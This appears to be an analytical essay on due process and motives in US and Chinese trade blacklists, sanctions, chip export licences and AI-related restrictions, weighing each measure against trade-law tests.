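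Ralls could claim due process despite its Chinese owners because it was an American corporation. Hesai sued together with its American subsidiary, and Garcia went straight from noting that corporations are "persons" to asking what they had lost. Alibaba, which has American operations and shares that trade in New York, could probably claim due process too. A Chinese AI lab with no American office or staff probably could not. It might argue that selling model access to Americans online is a substantial connection, but that argument looks weak if the servers and staff are in China.

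A foreign company that cannot invoke the Constitution can still challenge the Pentagon's list under the Administrative Procedure Act. It cannot use the Act to challenge a factual error in its listing on the export blacklist, so Zhipu, for example, would probably have to rely on the committee to admit a mistake.

### Corrections without a due process ruling

The phone maker Xiaomi got off an earlier version of the Pentagon's list without a ruling on due process. The Pentagon listed it on 14 January 2021, and a presidential order would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's two main reasons were that Xiaomi was investing in 5G networks and AI, and that a Chinese ministry had given its founder, Lei Jun, an award for contributing to the state. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing after 57 days, relying on the Administrative Procedure Act. He noted that hundreds of entrepreneurs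 had received the award, including some in businesses such as infant formula, and that 5G and AI were becoming ordinary parts of consumer electronics. The Pentagon agreed in May to remove the company.

WuXi won in much the same way in 2026. Boasberg found factual flaws in all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Both companies could have answered the Pentagon's points with public information, so giving them notice would have been little trouble for the government and might have prevented both defeats. But these cases do not show how often the Pentagon is wrong, because companies with strong evidence are the most likely to sue.

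A court can also find that the law does not allow the measure. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the 1977 emergency act does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the power to "regulate" imports during an emergency. The majority held that this does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

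The ruling limits what a president can do in an emergency, but it probably would not help a Chinese lab whose assets the Treasury had frozen, because the act expressly allows officials to block property and prohibit transactions. Officials can still apply a valid measure to the wrong company. The importers were also better placed than most blacklisted companies because they could ask the government to return money they had paid. Trump replaced some of the lost tariffs almost at once under a 1974 trade law, which limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

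In 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans set a narrower limit on the same act. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency and that North Korean hackers had used. Part of the service consisted of programs that nobody could alter or switch off. 841 days after the Treasury imposed the sanctions, the court ruled that these programs were not anyone's "property", so the Treasury could not block them.

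### What each instrument offers

The table shows the process each instrument gives its target. The last column shows the time from the measure to the first order or settlement that gave an actual target some relief, whether or not officials admitted a mistake.

| | Notice | Access to evidence | Right of reply | Independent decision-maker | Days to first correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Export blacklist** | None required beforehand | A short published reason | Petition to the same committee afterwards | A court, on legal powers and constitutional claims only | About 240 (Sandvine, which changed its business) |
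| **"Is informed" letter** | The letter itself | None required | Informal talks | As for the export blacklist | 18 (Anthropic's Fable 5, by negotiation) |
| **Treasury sanctions** | Normally afterwards | Unclassified file, on request | Petition afterwards, with no deadline for an answer | A court, with deference | 841 (Tornado Cash) |
| **Chinese military companies list** | Before listing since *Hesai*, if the company has constitutional rights | Published reasons; unclassified material before listing since *Hesai* | Before listing since *Hesai* | A court, with deference | About 60 (WuXi); 930 for Hesai, which stayed on the list |
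| **§ 3252 designation** | None required by the statute | For Anthropic, only after it sued | For Anthropic, 30 days to appeal afterwards | A trial court, though the law limits review in some cases | 23 (Anthropic) |
| **§ 4713 exclusion** | Before, unless urgent | For Anthropic, 15 days after notice | Before, unless urgent | The D.C. Circuit, with deference | None; the court upheld Anthropic's exclusion after 205 days |

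Anthropic got relief from its § 3252 designation within 23 days, faster than any other company that went to court, because a judge issued a preliminary injunction. A company can get one only if the court has real power to review the facts or the law, so a blacklisted company cannot count on the same speed. Anthropic's 18-day negotiation was faster, but the company had to make commitments to get the order lifted.

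### When a hearing should come first

A simple calculation shows when waiting for a hearing is worth it. Suppose the government is considering whether to list a company:

- *p* is the chance that the listing would be wrong.
- *L* is what the company loses each day it is listed.
- *d* is the number of days before someone corrects a wrong listing.
- *h* is the harm to the public each day that a company that belongs on the list stays off it.
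- *w* is the number of days a hearing takes.

If officials list the company first, the expected loss from a mistake is *p·L·d*. If they hold the hearing first, the expected loss from the delay is (1 − *p*)·*h·w*, because the delay does harm only when the company belongs on the list. If a hearing catches every mistake, holding it first is better when *p·L·d* exceeds (1 − *p*)·*h·w*.

In a hypothetical case, a decision has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, a wrong decision causes losses of $5 million a day and takes 180 days to correct, and a hearing takes 30 days. The expected cost of a mistake is 0.2 × $5 million × 180, or $180 million. If delaying a correct decision causes *h* dollars of harm a day, the expected cost of waiting for the hearing is 0.8 × 30 × *h*, or 24*h*. The hearing should come first if *h* is below $7.5 million.

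If officials are wrong only once in fifty cases, the expected cost of a mistake falls to $18 million and the cost of waiting is 29.4 times the daily harm, so the threshold drops to about $0.6 million a day. Much of the disagreement about notice is therefore about *p*, the chance that officials are wrong. Officials who trust their files see notice as a pointless delay, while a company that has found a gross error in its own file expects errors in other files.

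The time taken to correct a mistake matters as much as the chance of making one. With the same one-in-five chance of error, the threshold is about $2.4 million for Xiaomi's 57 days and almost $39 million for Hesai's 930 days, after which Hesai was still on the list. The less a company can do after a listing, the stronger its case for a hearing beforehand. The export blacklist does badly by this measure because it offers neither an advance hearing nor much review afterwards.

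The assumption about hearings is generous. If a hearing caught only half the mistakes, the first threshold would fall from $7.5 million to $3.75 million. The formula also leaves out the harm a hearing could cause by wrongly clearing a dangerous company. It counts a dollar lost by the company as equal to a dollar of public harm, but some of the lost sales go to competitors, so the economy as a whole loses less.

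For government purchases, each day spent waiting for a company's reply often does almost no harm. The Pentagon can stop buying Hesai's sensors tomorrow without listing the company, so the only loss during the wait is the warning that a listing gives others. The workload of considering replies is also modest. Of the 65 names added to the list in June 2026, only 17 were new parent companies and the rest were subsidiaries of companies already listed, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military* (2026).

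### Secrecy, stockpiling and the flight of assets

Officials object that a hearing would expose their sources. The courts have largely met this objection by requiring the government to disclose only unclassified material, while a judge can read the classified part in private. As a result, a company may have to answer a case without seeing the most important evidence against it. In a case about Al Haramain, an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, a federal appeals court suggested that the Treasury could have written an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the secret file. The charity still lost on this point because the court found the Treasury's errors harmless.

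Stockpiling is a better reason for listing companies without notice. A buyer that learns it will be on the export blacklist in 30 days can order several years' worth of chips. Huawei built up large stocks in 2020, when Commerce gave 120 days' notice before a rule cutting it off from many foreign-made chips took full effect. Advance notice would have mattered less for Zhipu, which already could not buy the most advanced American chips. Stockpiling is not a concern when the government wants to stop buying from a company, as with Hesai or Anthropic.

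Asset flight is the strongest objection, because the harm comes all at once instead of building up with each day of the hearing. The formula can allow for this if a single sum for the harm replaces *h·w*. In the first example, the expected cost of a mistake was $180 million. Dividing that by 0.8, the chance that the target belongs on the list, gives $225 million. Surprise would be the better choice if the escape of a guilty target's assets would do more harm than that. In many freezes the harm would be smaller, but few targets lose the $5 million a day assumed in that example. At a loss of $50,000 a day, the threshold is only $2.25 million, which a well-funded smuggling network could easily exceed.

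## Lists as bargaining chips and instruments of retaliation

The argument for listing a company without a hearing depends on officials acting once they think the company is dangerous. Between October 2025 and November 2026 the Commerce Department added nobody to its export blacklist, the Entity List, although an interagency committee had already approved more than 100 additions.

### Approved but not published

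Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* made the backlog public on 16 June 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter. The committee had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and the others during 2025, but Commerce had not published their names. According to one source, at least 75 of the companies worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others had supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland.

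An unpublished listing has no legal effect. American suppliers can keep shipping to the company, and the company has no decision to petition against, even if newspapers have reported that officials consider it a threat. The committee has 30 days to vote, but no similar deadline seems to apply to publishing the result. An agency that loses a vote can appeal, but the rules do not seem to cover an agency that wins a vote and then finds that the listing is not published.

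The delay also makes the list less useful to honest suppliers. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 possible customers, of whom 20 are dangerous, and the committee has identified 18 of the 20. If Commerce publishes all 18 names, 2 of the 982 unlisted customers are dangerous, or about 0.2%. If it holds back nine names, 11 of the 991 unlisted customers are dangerous, or about 1.1%. An unlisted customer is then more than five times as likely to be dangerous. One of Reuters' sources said that listing obscure companies matters even more than listing famous ones because suppliers may not know what the obscure ones do.

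Little of the backlog seems to have cleared since June. Shepardson (2026) reported in *Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* that the list had still not grown when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia on 12 November. The gap between additions was the longest in more than a decade. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the same day, urging him to deny CXMT access to American technology.

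The gap ended on 23 November, when Megaspeed and six others were listed. Bot Mutiny names all seven, and neither DeepSeek nor CXMT is among them. DeepSeek's products are still banned in federal agencies, but that ban does not stop anyone from selling to the company.

Even the Megaspeed listing drew complaints that it was too mild. Commerce left out the footnote it often uses to extend a ban to foreign-made chips, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. The bureau answered that its general rules on advanced chips already cover those made abroad, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). If the bureau is right, the omission makes no practical difference and isn't evidence of a concession to Beijing.

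### Who held back, and why

In Megaspeed's case, President Trump told reporters, "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* (2026) reports that he attributed Lutnick's delay to a wish to avoid tension with Beijing. Trump said he understood both sides and would not dismiss Lutnick.

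Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Nvidia's partner Megaspeed. "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," he said on television. He said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's Office had favoured the listing for months, according to Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026). The trade representative has no seat on the committee, but the other three would be a majority of its five members when the Treasury takes part. If Bessent's account is right, the votes were available, but the listing still depended on Commerce, which chairs the committee and publishes the result.

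The evidence about the rest of the backlog is weaker. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalation. The bureau did not answer Reuters' questions about the delay. An earlier report said the decision on DeepSeek rested with the White House. Trump's remark makes the sources' account more believable, but he was speaking about one company in Singapore.

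There are other explanations for the delay over Megaspeed. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, report that sources thought Lutnick was protecting the trade truce, but also cite a newspaper report that Kessler stopped the investigation after Nvidia intervened. Senator Maria Cantwell repeated that allegation in a letter to Lutnick, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). By another account, Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. These explanations are compatible, since officials who already wanted to delay could have welcomed a request from prosecutors.

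Bessent is an awkward source to cite against exchanging security measures for commercial peace, because he led the American side in the 2025 trade talks that produced such an exchange.

### The affiliates rule

The measure exchanged in those talks was the affiliates rule, Commerce's rule covering companies at least half owned by listed parties. It took effect on 29 September 2025 and would have required suppliers to trace their customers' owners, not just check their names.

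China's commerce ministry announced broad controls on rare earths ten days later. These metals go into the magnets used in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. The next day, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and the White House then published the terms. The United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China would suspend the October rare-earth controls for a year. China also agreed to suspend or remove the countermeasures it had taken since March, including its listings of American companies.

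The White House itself described the suspension as part of a trade deal. Nobody had found that listed companies had stopped using subsidiaries.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier, Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security filed a notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), keeping it in place until 10 January 2027. The bureau gave no reason for the extension, and said it had not considered the public comments on the rule but would do so in later rulemaking. Companies had already spent a year unsure whether to build ownership checks for a rule that might return, and will now be unsure for two more months.

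Beijing was more open about the reason. On the day the American notice appeared, China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 US entities, also for two months. A spokesperson said the move implemented an agreement from the two sides' eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching periods make it very likely that the American extension came from the same talks, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents it that way.

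### Licences for a share of the revenue

Commerce has also turned a security restriction into a source of income. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China, now needed a licence. Its stated concern was that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. The administration reversed itself in July, and Lutnick said it had included the chips in the trade deal over magnets. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that AMD, its main American rival, would pay the same on a comparable chip. He said he had first asked for 20%.

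In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the United States. The next month, the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

There are three main legal objections:

- **The ban on fees.** The 2018 export control act forbids charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The government can answer that the companies pay on sales and not on applications. But the licence would presumably not have been granted without the promise to pay.
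- **The Export Clause.** The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court enforced this clause strictly in 1996, when it struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods, and again in 1998, when it struck down a harbour charge on exports. However, Nvidia's chips are made mostly in Taiwan, and a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to China has arguably not left any state.
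- **The power to tax.** In the tariff case of February 2026, the Supreme Court held that a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. A company could argue by analogy that a power to license exports does not include a power to sell the licences.

The administration found a way around the first two objections for the H200. Commerce required the chips to be independently tested in the United States before going to China, so they had to be imported first. In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips that included the H200, exempting chips that stay for use in American data centres. The government could then collect its share at import, where the Constitution allows duties, under a 1962 trade law that the tariff ruling did not concern. But that law is meant for imports that threaten national security, and using it here implies that chips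 brought in for testing on their way to China are a threat, while those that stay in American data centres are not.

A court may never decide these questions. The companies that pay would rather sell at a discount than not sell, and competitors and taxpayers would have trouble showing that the arrangement injured them in a way a court can remedy.

The payment also does little for security. Suppose a chip costs $30 to make and sells for $100. A 25% share reduces the seller's margin from $70 to $45, which still leaves a strong incentive to sell. The share would protect security only if it reduced the number of chips China received, and then the government would earn less. Defenders of the policy argue instead that selling China chips below the best keeps its developers dependent on American hardware and slows the growth of Chinese alternatives. That could be right, but it supports allowing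 the sales whether or not the government takes a share.

### One round of retaliation

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies shows that a listing can provoke a response against companies that had no part in it. In February 2026 the Federal Register published a version of the list that named Alibaba and Baidu, and the Pentagon withdrew it almost at once. US officials travelled to China in May. On 8 June the Pentagon published a list that named Alibaba and Baidu, along with Tencent, which had been on it since January 2025.

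The order of events suggests that the Pentagon was waiting for the diplomacy to finish, but this is an inference from dates. Such a delay would be harder to defend legally than a delay over the Entity List, because Congress wrote that the Secretary of Defense "shall" identify the companies that meet the military list's definition, whereas Commerce "may" list a company that meets its test.

On 22 June, two weeks after the Pentagon's list came out, China took export and procurement measures against 56 American entities. The procurement measures resemble the list, whose main legal effect is to keep named companies out of US government contracts. The export measures went further, because the Pentagon's list does not by itself stop anyone from selling goods to a listed company such as Alibaba. An American defence contractor with no government customers in China loses nothing from the procurement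 measures, but it may lose a great deal if it cannot get Chinese components or metals.

Beijing's motive is again partly inferred from timing, though the two-week gap is short and the procurement measures match closely. The 56 entities had no say in whether the Pentagon listed Alibaba, and they had no court to turn to comparable to the American one where Alibaba could challenge its listing.

### China's instruments

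China has built its own set of trade instruments since 2020, several of them modelled on American ones.

| Instrument | What officials can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Export control list** | Forbid Chinese exporters to send a named foreign party dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses | The 16 US entities listed in April 2025, with the measures now suspended |
| **Unreliable Entity List** | Bar a foreign company from trade with China or new investment there | Lockheed Martin, in 2023, over arms sales to Taiwan |
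| **Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law** | Freeze assets, refuse visas and forbid dealings | Skydio, an American maker of autonomous drones, which lost its Chinese battery supply in 2024 |
| **Cybersecurity review** | Keep a product out of critical infrastructure | The American memory-chip maker Micron, in 2023 |
| **Catalogue of restricted technologies** | Require approval before a technology leaves China | Recommendation algorithms, added in 2020 while Washington was pressing for a sale of TikTok |

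A company that China sanctions under the 2021 law has even fewer legal options than a company on the American blacklist, because the law makes the government's decision final.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and later open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register any export of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

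Beijing's draft is narrower than Lutnick's action against Anthropic in one respect, because it exempts foreigners' use of a model over the internet. Lutnick treated such use of Claude Fable 5 as an export. The exemption benefits Chinese labs that want foreign customers and labs that give their models away.

The ministry said that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft appeared less than four weeks before the trade truce was due to expire, and a draft is useful in a negotiation because it can easily be softened. But the growing value of Chinese models and the wish to keep the best engineering in China would be reason enough for controls even without a negotiation.

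### Pressure on other governments

Washington has also used access to its technology to press other governments to repeal laws it dislikes. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries that did not repeal their digital taxes or digital-market rules. Canada had dropped its digital services tax two months earlier, after he broke off trade talks over it. In December the US Trade Representative's Office warned the European Union of fees or restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including the French AI lab Mistral.

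These threats were about digital taxes and platform rules rather than AI statutes. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay parts of the EU's AI Act, but it cited technical standards that were not ready. American pressure may have made the delay more attractive to some governments, but the public record does not establish that it caused the delay.

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, which concerns AI more directly, requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers that report to Commerce. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status in the export-control system, and blacklisting of the people and companies involved. A company's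 listing could then depend partly on whether its government tolerates evasion. According to Bot Mutiny, Singapore's prime minister said days after the rule came out that he did not want companies to use the country to get round American export controls. Commerce was keen to share responsibility for the rule, and its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

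European governments have mostly used public purchasing. In its Apply AI strategy of October 2025, the European Commission encouraged public bodies to take a "buy European" approach to AI, especially for open-source systems. The EU also has a procurement instrument designed for reciprocity, which it used in June 2025 to keep Chinese medical-device makers out of large public contracts, on the ground that China excluded European ones. China responded with a matching exclusion in July. Neither side had to claim that the other's medical devices were a security threat, so a government can gain leverage this way without making a finding about any company.

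### Whether a security finding may be traded

Defenders of this use of economic power can argue that the law supports it. The test for the export blacklist covers threats to "national security or foreign policy interests", and relations with Beijing are a foreign policy interest. Congress also made the listing power discretionary and gave it to officials who answer to an elected president.

Withholding listings can also be a security decision. American arms makers need Chinese rare earths. If publishing 100 names led Beijing to cut off the magnets for missiles and aircraft, the listings could weaken the military they were meant to protect. A president who withholds them to keep the magnets coming is weighing one security interest against another, and no committee of export officials or federal judge is better placed to do that. Sanctions also work as pressure only if the government is willing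 to lift them, which is why the Treasury removed the aluminium producer Rusal from its list once its sanctioned owner had given up control.

Rusal got relief from sanctions by changing what had prompted them. But whether DeepSeek is listed depends on relations between Washington and Beijing, and its own conduct has no effect. The same is true of the American entities on China's lists. Lists used this way give companies no reason to change their conduct.

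Former officials have objected to using the list this way. "Trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool," Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters. Rare-earth shipments do not affect whether the committee's finding that DeepSeek poses a risk is correct. If outsiders see listings come and go with the state of trade talks, they will reasonably suspect that some were never about risk. Allies that Washington asks to adopt matching controls usually cannot see the American evidence, so they have to decide whether to trust it.

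Some evidence of this drawback predates the AI disputes. In 2018 Commerce banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken the terms of an earlier sanctions settlement. Within a month Trump announced that he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business, citing jobs in China. The ban ended that July after the company agreed to pay a further $1 billion and replace its board. That December Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the telecoms company Huawei, at Washington's request. Trump said he might intervene in her case if that would help secure a trade deal, and her lawyers used the remark to argue that the extradition was an abuse of process. The Canadian court never ruled on this argument, because she reached an agreement with American prosecutors in 2021 and went home.

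The objection is stronger for the unpublished listings than for the affiliates rule. When the administration suspended the rule, everyone could see what it had given up and received, and Congress could judge the bargain. It gave up the listings in private, and legislators have since tried to get the reasons by other means. Senator Elizabeth Warren invoked a statutory power in July to demand information on the enforcement of chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill in November that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide on Megaspeed, with interim restrictions.

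## Safety aims and protectionism

Almost every restriction on a foreign AI company helps some domestic one. When federal offices drop DeepSeek, American labs have one fewer competitor for that business, and when Chinese developers cannot rent advanced chips, American developers face weaker rivals. The benefit alone does not prove protectionism, because a genuine safety measure can have the same effect. Officials' motives are usually mixed and outsiders can rarely prove them, so a more practical test is whether someone who cared only about safety would have designed the measure the same way. Trade lawyers have worked on that question for decades, since governments often say their import bans protect health or national security.

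### What trade law asks

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a government break its ordinary rules when a measure is "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO) decide whether a measure is necessary by weighing the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. The complaining country can then show that the measure is unnecessary by proposing an alternative that is reasonably available, protects equally well and restricts trade less. The exception does not cover measures that discriminate arbitrarily between countries or are a "disguised restriction on international trade".

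In 2007, Brazil lost a WTO case over its ban on imports of retreaded tyres. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban could be necessary, because mosquitoes breed in water that collects in old tyres. But it found that Brazil had applied the ban in a discriminatory way by exempting tyres from its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, even though those tyres posed the same risk.

National security has its own exception, Article XXI, which is far more lenient. A government may take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, including when supplying a military establishment and in "war or other emergency in international relations". Article XXI does not forbid discrimination. The United States has long argued that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies.

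A WTO panel first interpreted the article in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail to Central Asia. The panel rejected the claim that only the government invoking the article can judge whether it applies, and held that a panel could decide whether an emergency existed. It otherwise left Russia considerable freedom. Russia had to state its security interest in good faith, and its measures had to be plausible as protection for that interest. The panel also required more detail about that interest the further a situation was from armed conflict. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was obvious.

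In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled against the United States in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The four countries had challenged the steel and aluminium tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2018 under the 1962 trade law he later used for chips. The government argued that a worldwide glut of steel threatened American security by weakening domestic mills, but the panels held that a glut is not an emergency in international relations. Later that month, another panel rejected a security defence of American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. It found that relations were strained, but not enough to count as an emergency.

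Washington appealed these rulings to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges. The rulings therefore have no legal force. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and that complaint does not appear to have reached a panel. In AI disputes, trade law is more useful for deciding what to ask about a government's restrictions than for obtaining a remedy.

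### Five tests for a safety measure

Officials should name the harm a restriction is meant to prevent and explain how the restricted product or company could cause it. Otherwise, nobody can judge whether the restriction is too broad or when it should end. The Russian case shows why this matters most when there is no war, and most AI disputes are far from armed conflict.

A model that helps a novice attack a power grid is equally dangerous whether engineers in Hangzhou or San Francisco trained it, so the same rule should apply to both. Some harms depend on nationality, since Beijing can demand the data on a Chinese company's servers but not on a Japanese company's. A rule can therefore fairly single out companies that a hostile government controls. That reason does not justify favouring domestic companies over those of allies, a mistake Brazil made in its restrictions on tyre imports.

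Under the necessity test, a restriction should be no wider than needed to prevent the harm. If a filter on dangerous answers would protect people just as well as a ban on the whole model, the ban probably has some other purpose, or officials drafted it in a hurry.

The WTO's agreement on food safety lets a government restrict imports provisionally when the science is incomplete, but the government must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. An AI safety measure should likewise end when the risk does. Domestic firms that it protects will want to keep it even then, so the government should publish the condition for lifting it. A company that knows the condition also has a reason to meet it.

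**A decision-maker who does not gain.** The officials who decide on a restriction should not collect money from it, bargain with it in trade talks or be responsible for promoting the industry it protects. Trade law has no such test, which comes from the older legal principle that nobody should judge their own case. Every government gains a little when its industries do well, so the test has to be narrow to be useful. A chip licence granted in return for a share of the revenue clearly fails it.

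These tests check for signs of a motive other than safety. They do not measure how well a restriction works, and a badly motivated rule can still make people safer.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to buy advanced American chips wherever they operate, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. But they could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, put China's access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

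On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to close this gap. The department skipped the usual advance notice and comment, something agencies often reserve for emergencies, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January.

Its main part requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, the most important of which is China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100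 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. An operator also needs a licence if it later starts renting to Chinese customers, and one that already rents to them must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

The rule makes it much harder to train a model on today's scale abroad, but it leaves room for smaller models and for running finished ones. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024, on chips with the same raw speed as the H100. A cluster of 760 such chips, which is within the limit, could complete that run in about five months.

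The second part is the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which exempts American-owned buyers if reporting conditions are met. A third part tightens the checks that chip factories must make before they produce advanced chips for designers in certain countries.

The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which officials had never enforced. The *Framework* had created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and Morrison Foerster notes that the category for model weights is gone. The department dropped this dedicated control five months after it treated foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 as an export, although weights are what a thief would most want to take abroad. There were good reasons to repeal the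 old rule, and industry and allies had objected to it strongly, but officials worried mainly about dangerous models might have kept the control on weights.

The rule is clear about the harms it is meant to prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation, and explains that large amounts of computing power can train and run the models that would support them. It also made some effort to keep the rule narrow by exempting the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use. But a Chinese carmaker or hospital group that rents 800 chips for harmless work is not exempt, so its supplier must obtain a licence, though officials will review applications case by case.

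Restricting Chinese companies makes sense if the harm is military. The exemption for American companies in the five named countries is much harder to justify. A French cloud company in Malaysia needs a licence for chips that an American competitor there can import after filling in a report. The best defence of the exemption is that American prosecutors can demand an American parent company's records and punish it. But the department could offer the same terms to any company that agreed to the same reporting and to inspections. A trade lawyer would call that a less restrictive alternative, and it would probably prevent smuggling about as well.

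Malaysia has a lot at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He refused to accept similar limits on Chinese or other foreign companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The American condition restricts where factories sell their chips, so it has more to do with industrial policy than with remote access.

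Officials and legislators have been open about having several aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule alongside a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). However, the rule costs American chipmakers sales, so it is hard to explain as protection for them. The American companies that gain are cloud providers and AI labs.

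China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing Chinese high-tech industry (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). If Beijing challenged the rule at the WTO, the United States could argue that chips for military AI count as goods supplying a military establishment, a defence that does not require an emergency. That argument is plausible for the limits on Chinese customers. It would not explain why a Japanese buyer in Thailand needs a licence and an American buyer there does not, though Article XXI does not require a government to explain discrimination as such.

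### How four measures do on the tests

The bans on Chinese models cover government systems, while the measures over distillation are mostly threats and warnings so far.

| | Chip rule | Fable order | Bans on Chinese models | Distillation measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated harm** | Yes. It names weapons, espionage and cyberattacks | Partly. The letter gave no reason; officials later cited a way round the safeguards | Mostly. Data may reach China's government, but not from weights that an agency runs itself | Partly. Officials mix lost sales and lost lead with the danger of copies that lack safeguards |
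| **Nationality** | Partly. The limit on Chinese firms fits a military harm; the exemption for American owners does not | Partly. It hit an American lab, so it shielded nobody at home, but it barred allies and left comparable models alone | Partly. State access to data explains a line around Chinese firms, but some bans name only DeepSeek | No. Officials name only Chinese firms, though American firms also distil models |
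| **Width** | Partly. Small users and recommendation systems are exempt, but other harmless large uses are not | No. It switched off all uses for everyone | Yes. Private users can carry on | It depends. Blocking accounts is narrow; blacklisting would stop almost all American goods |
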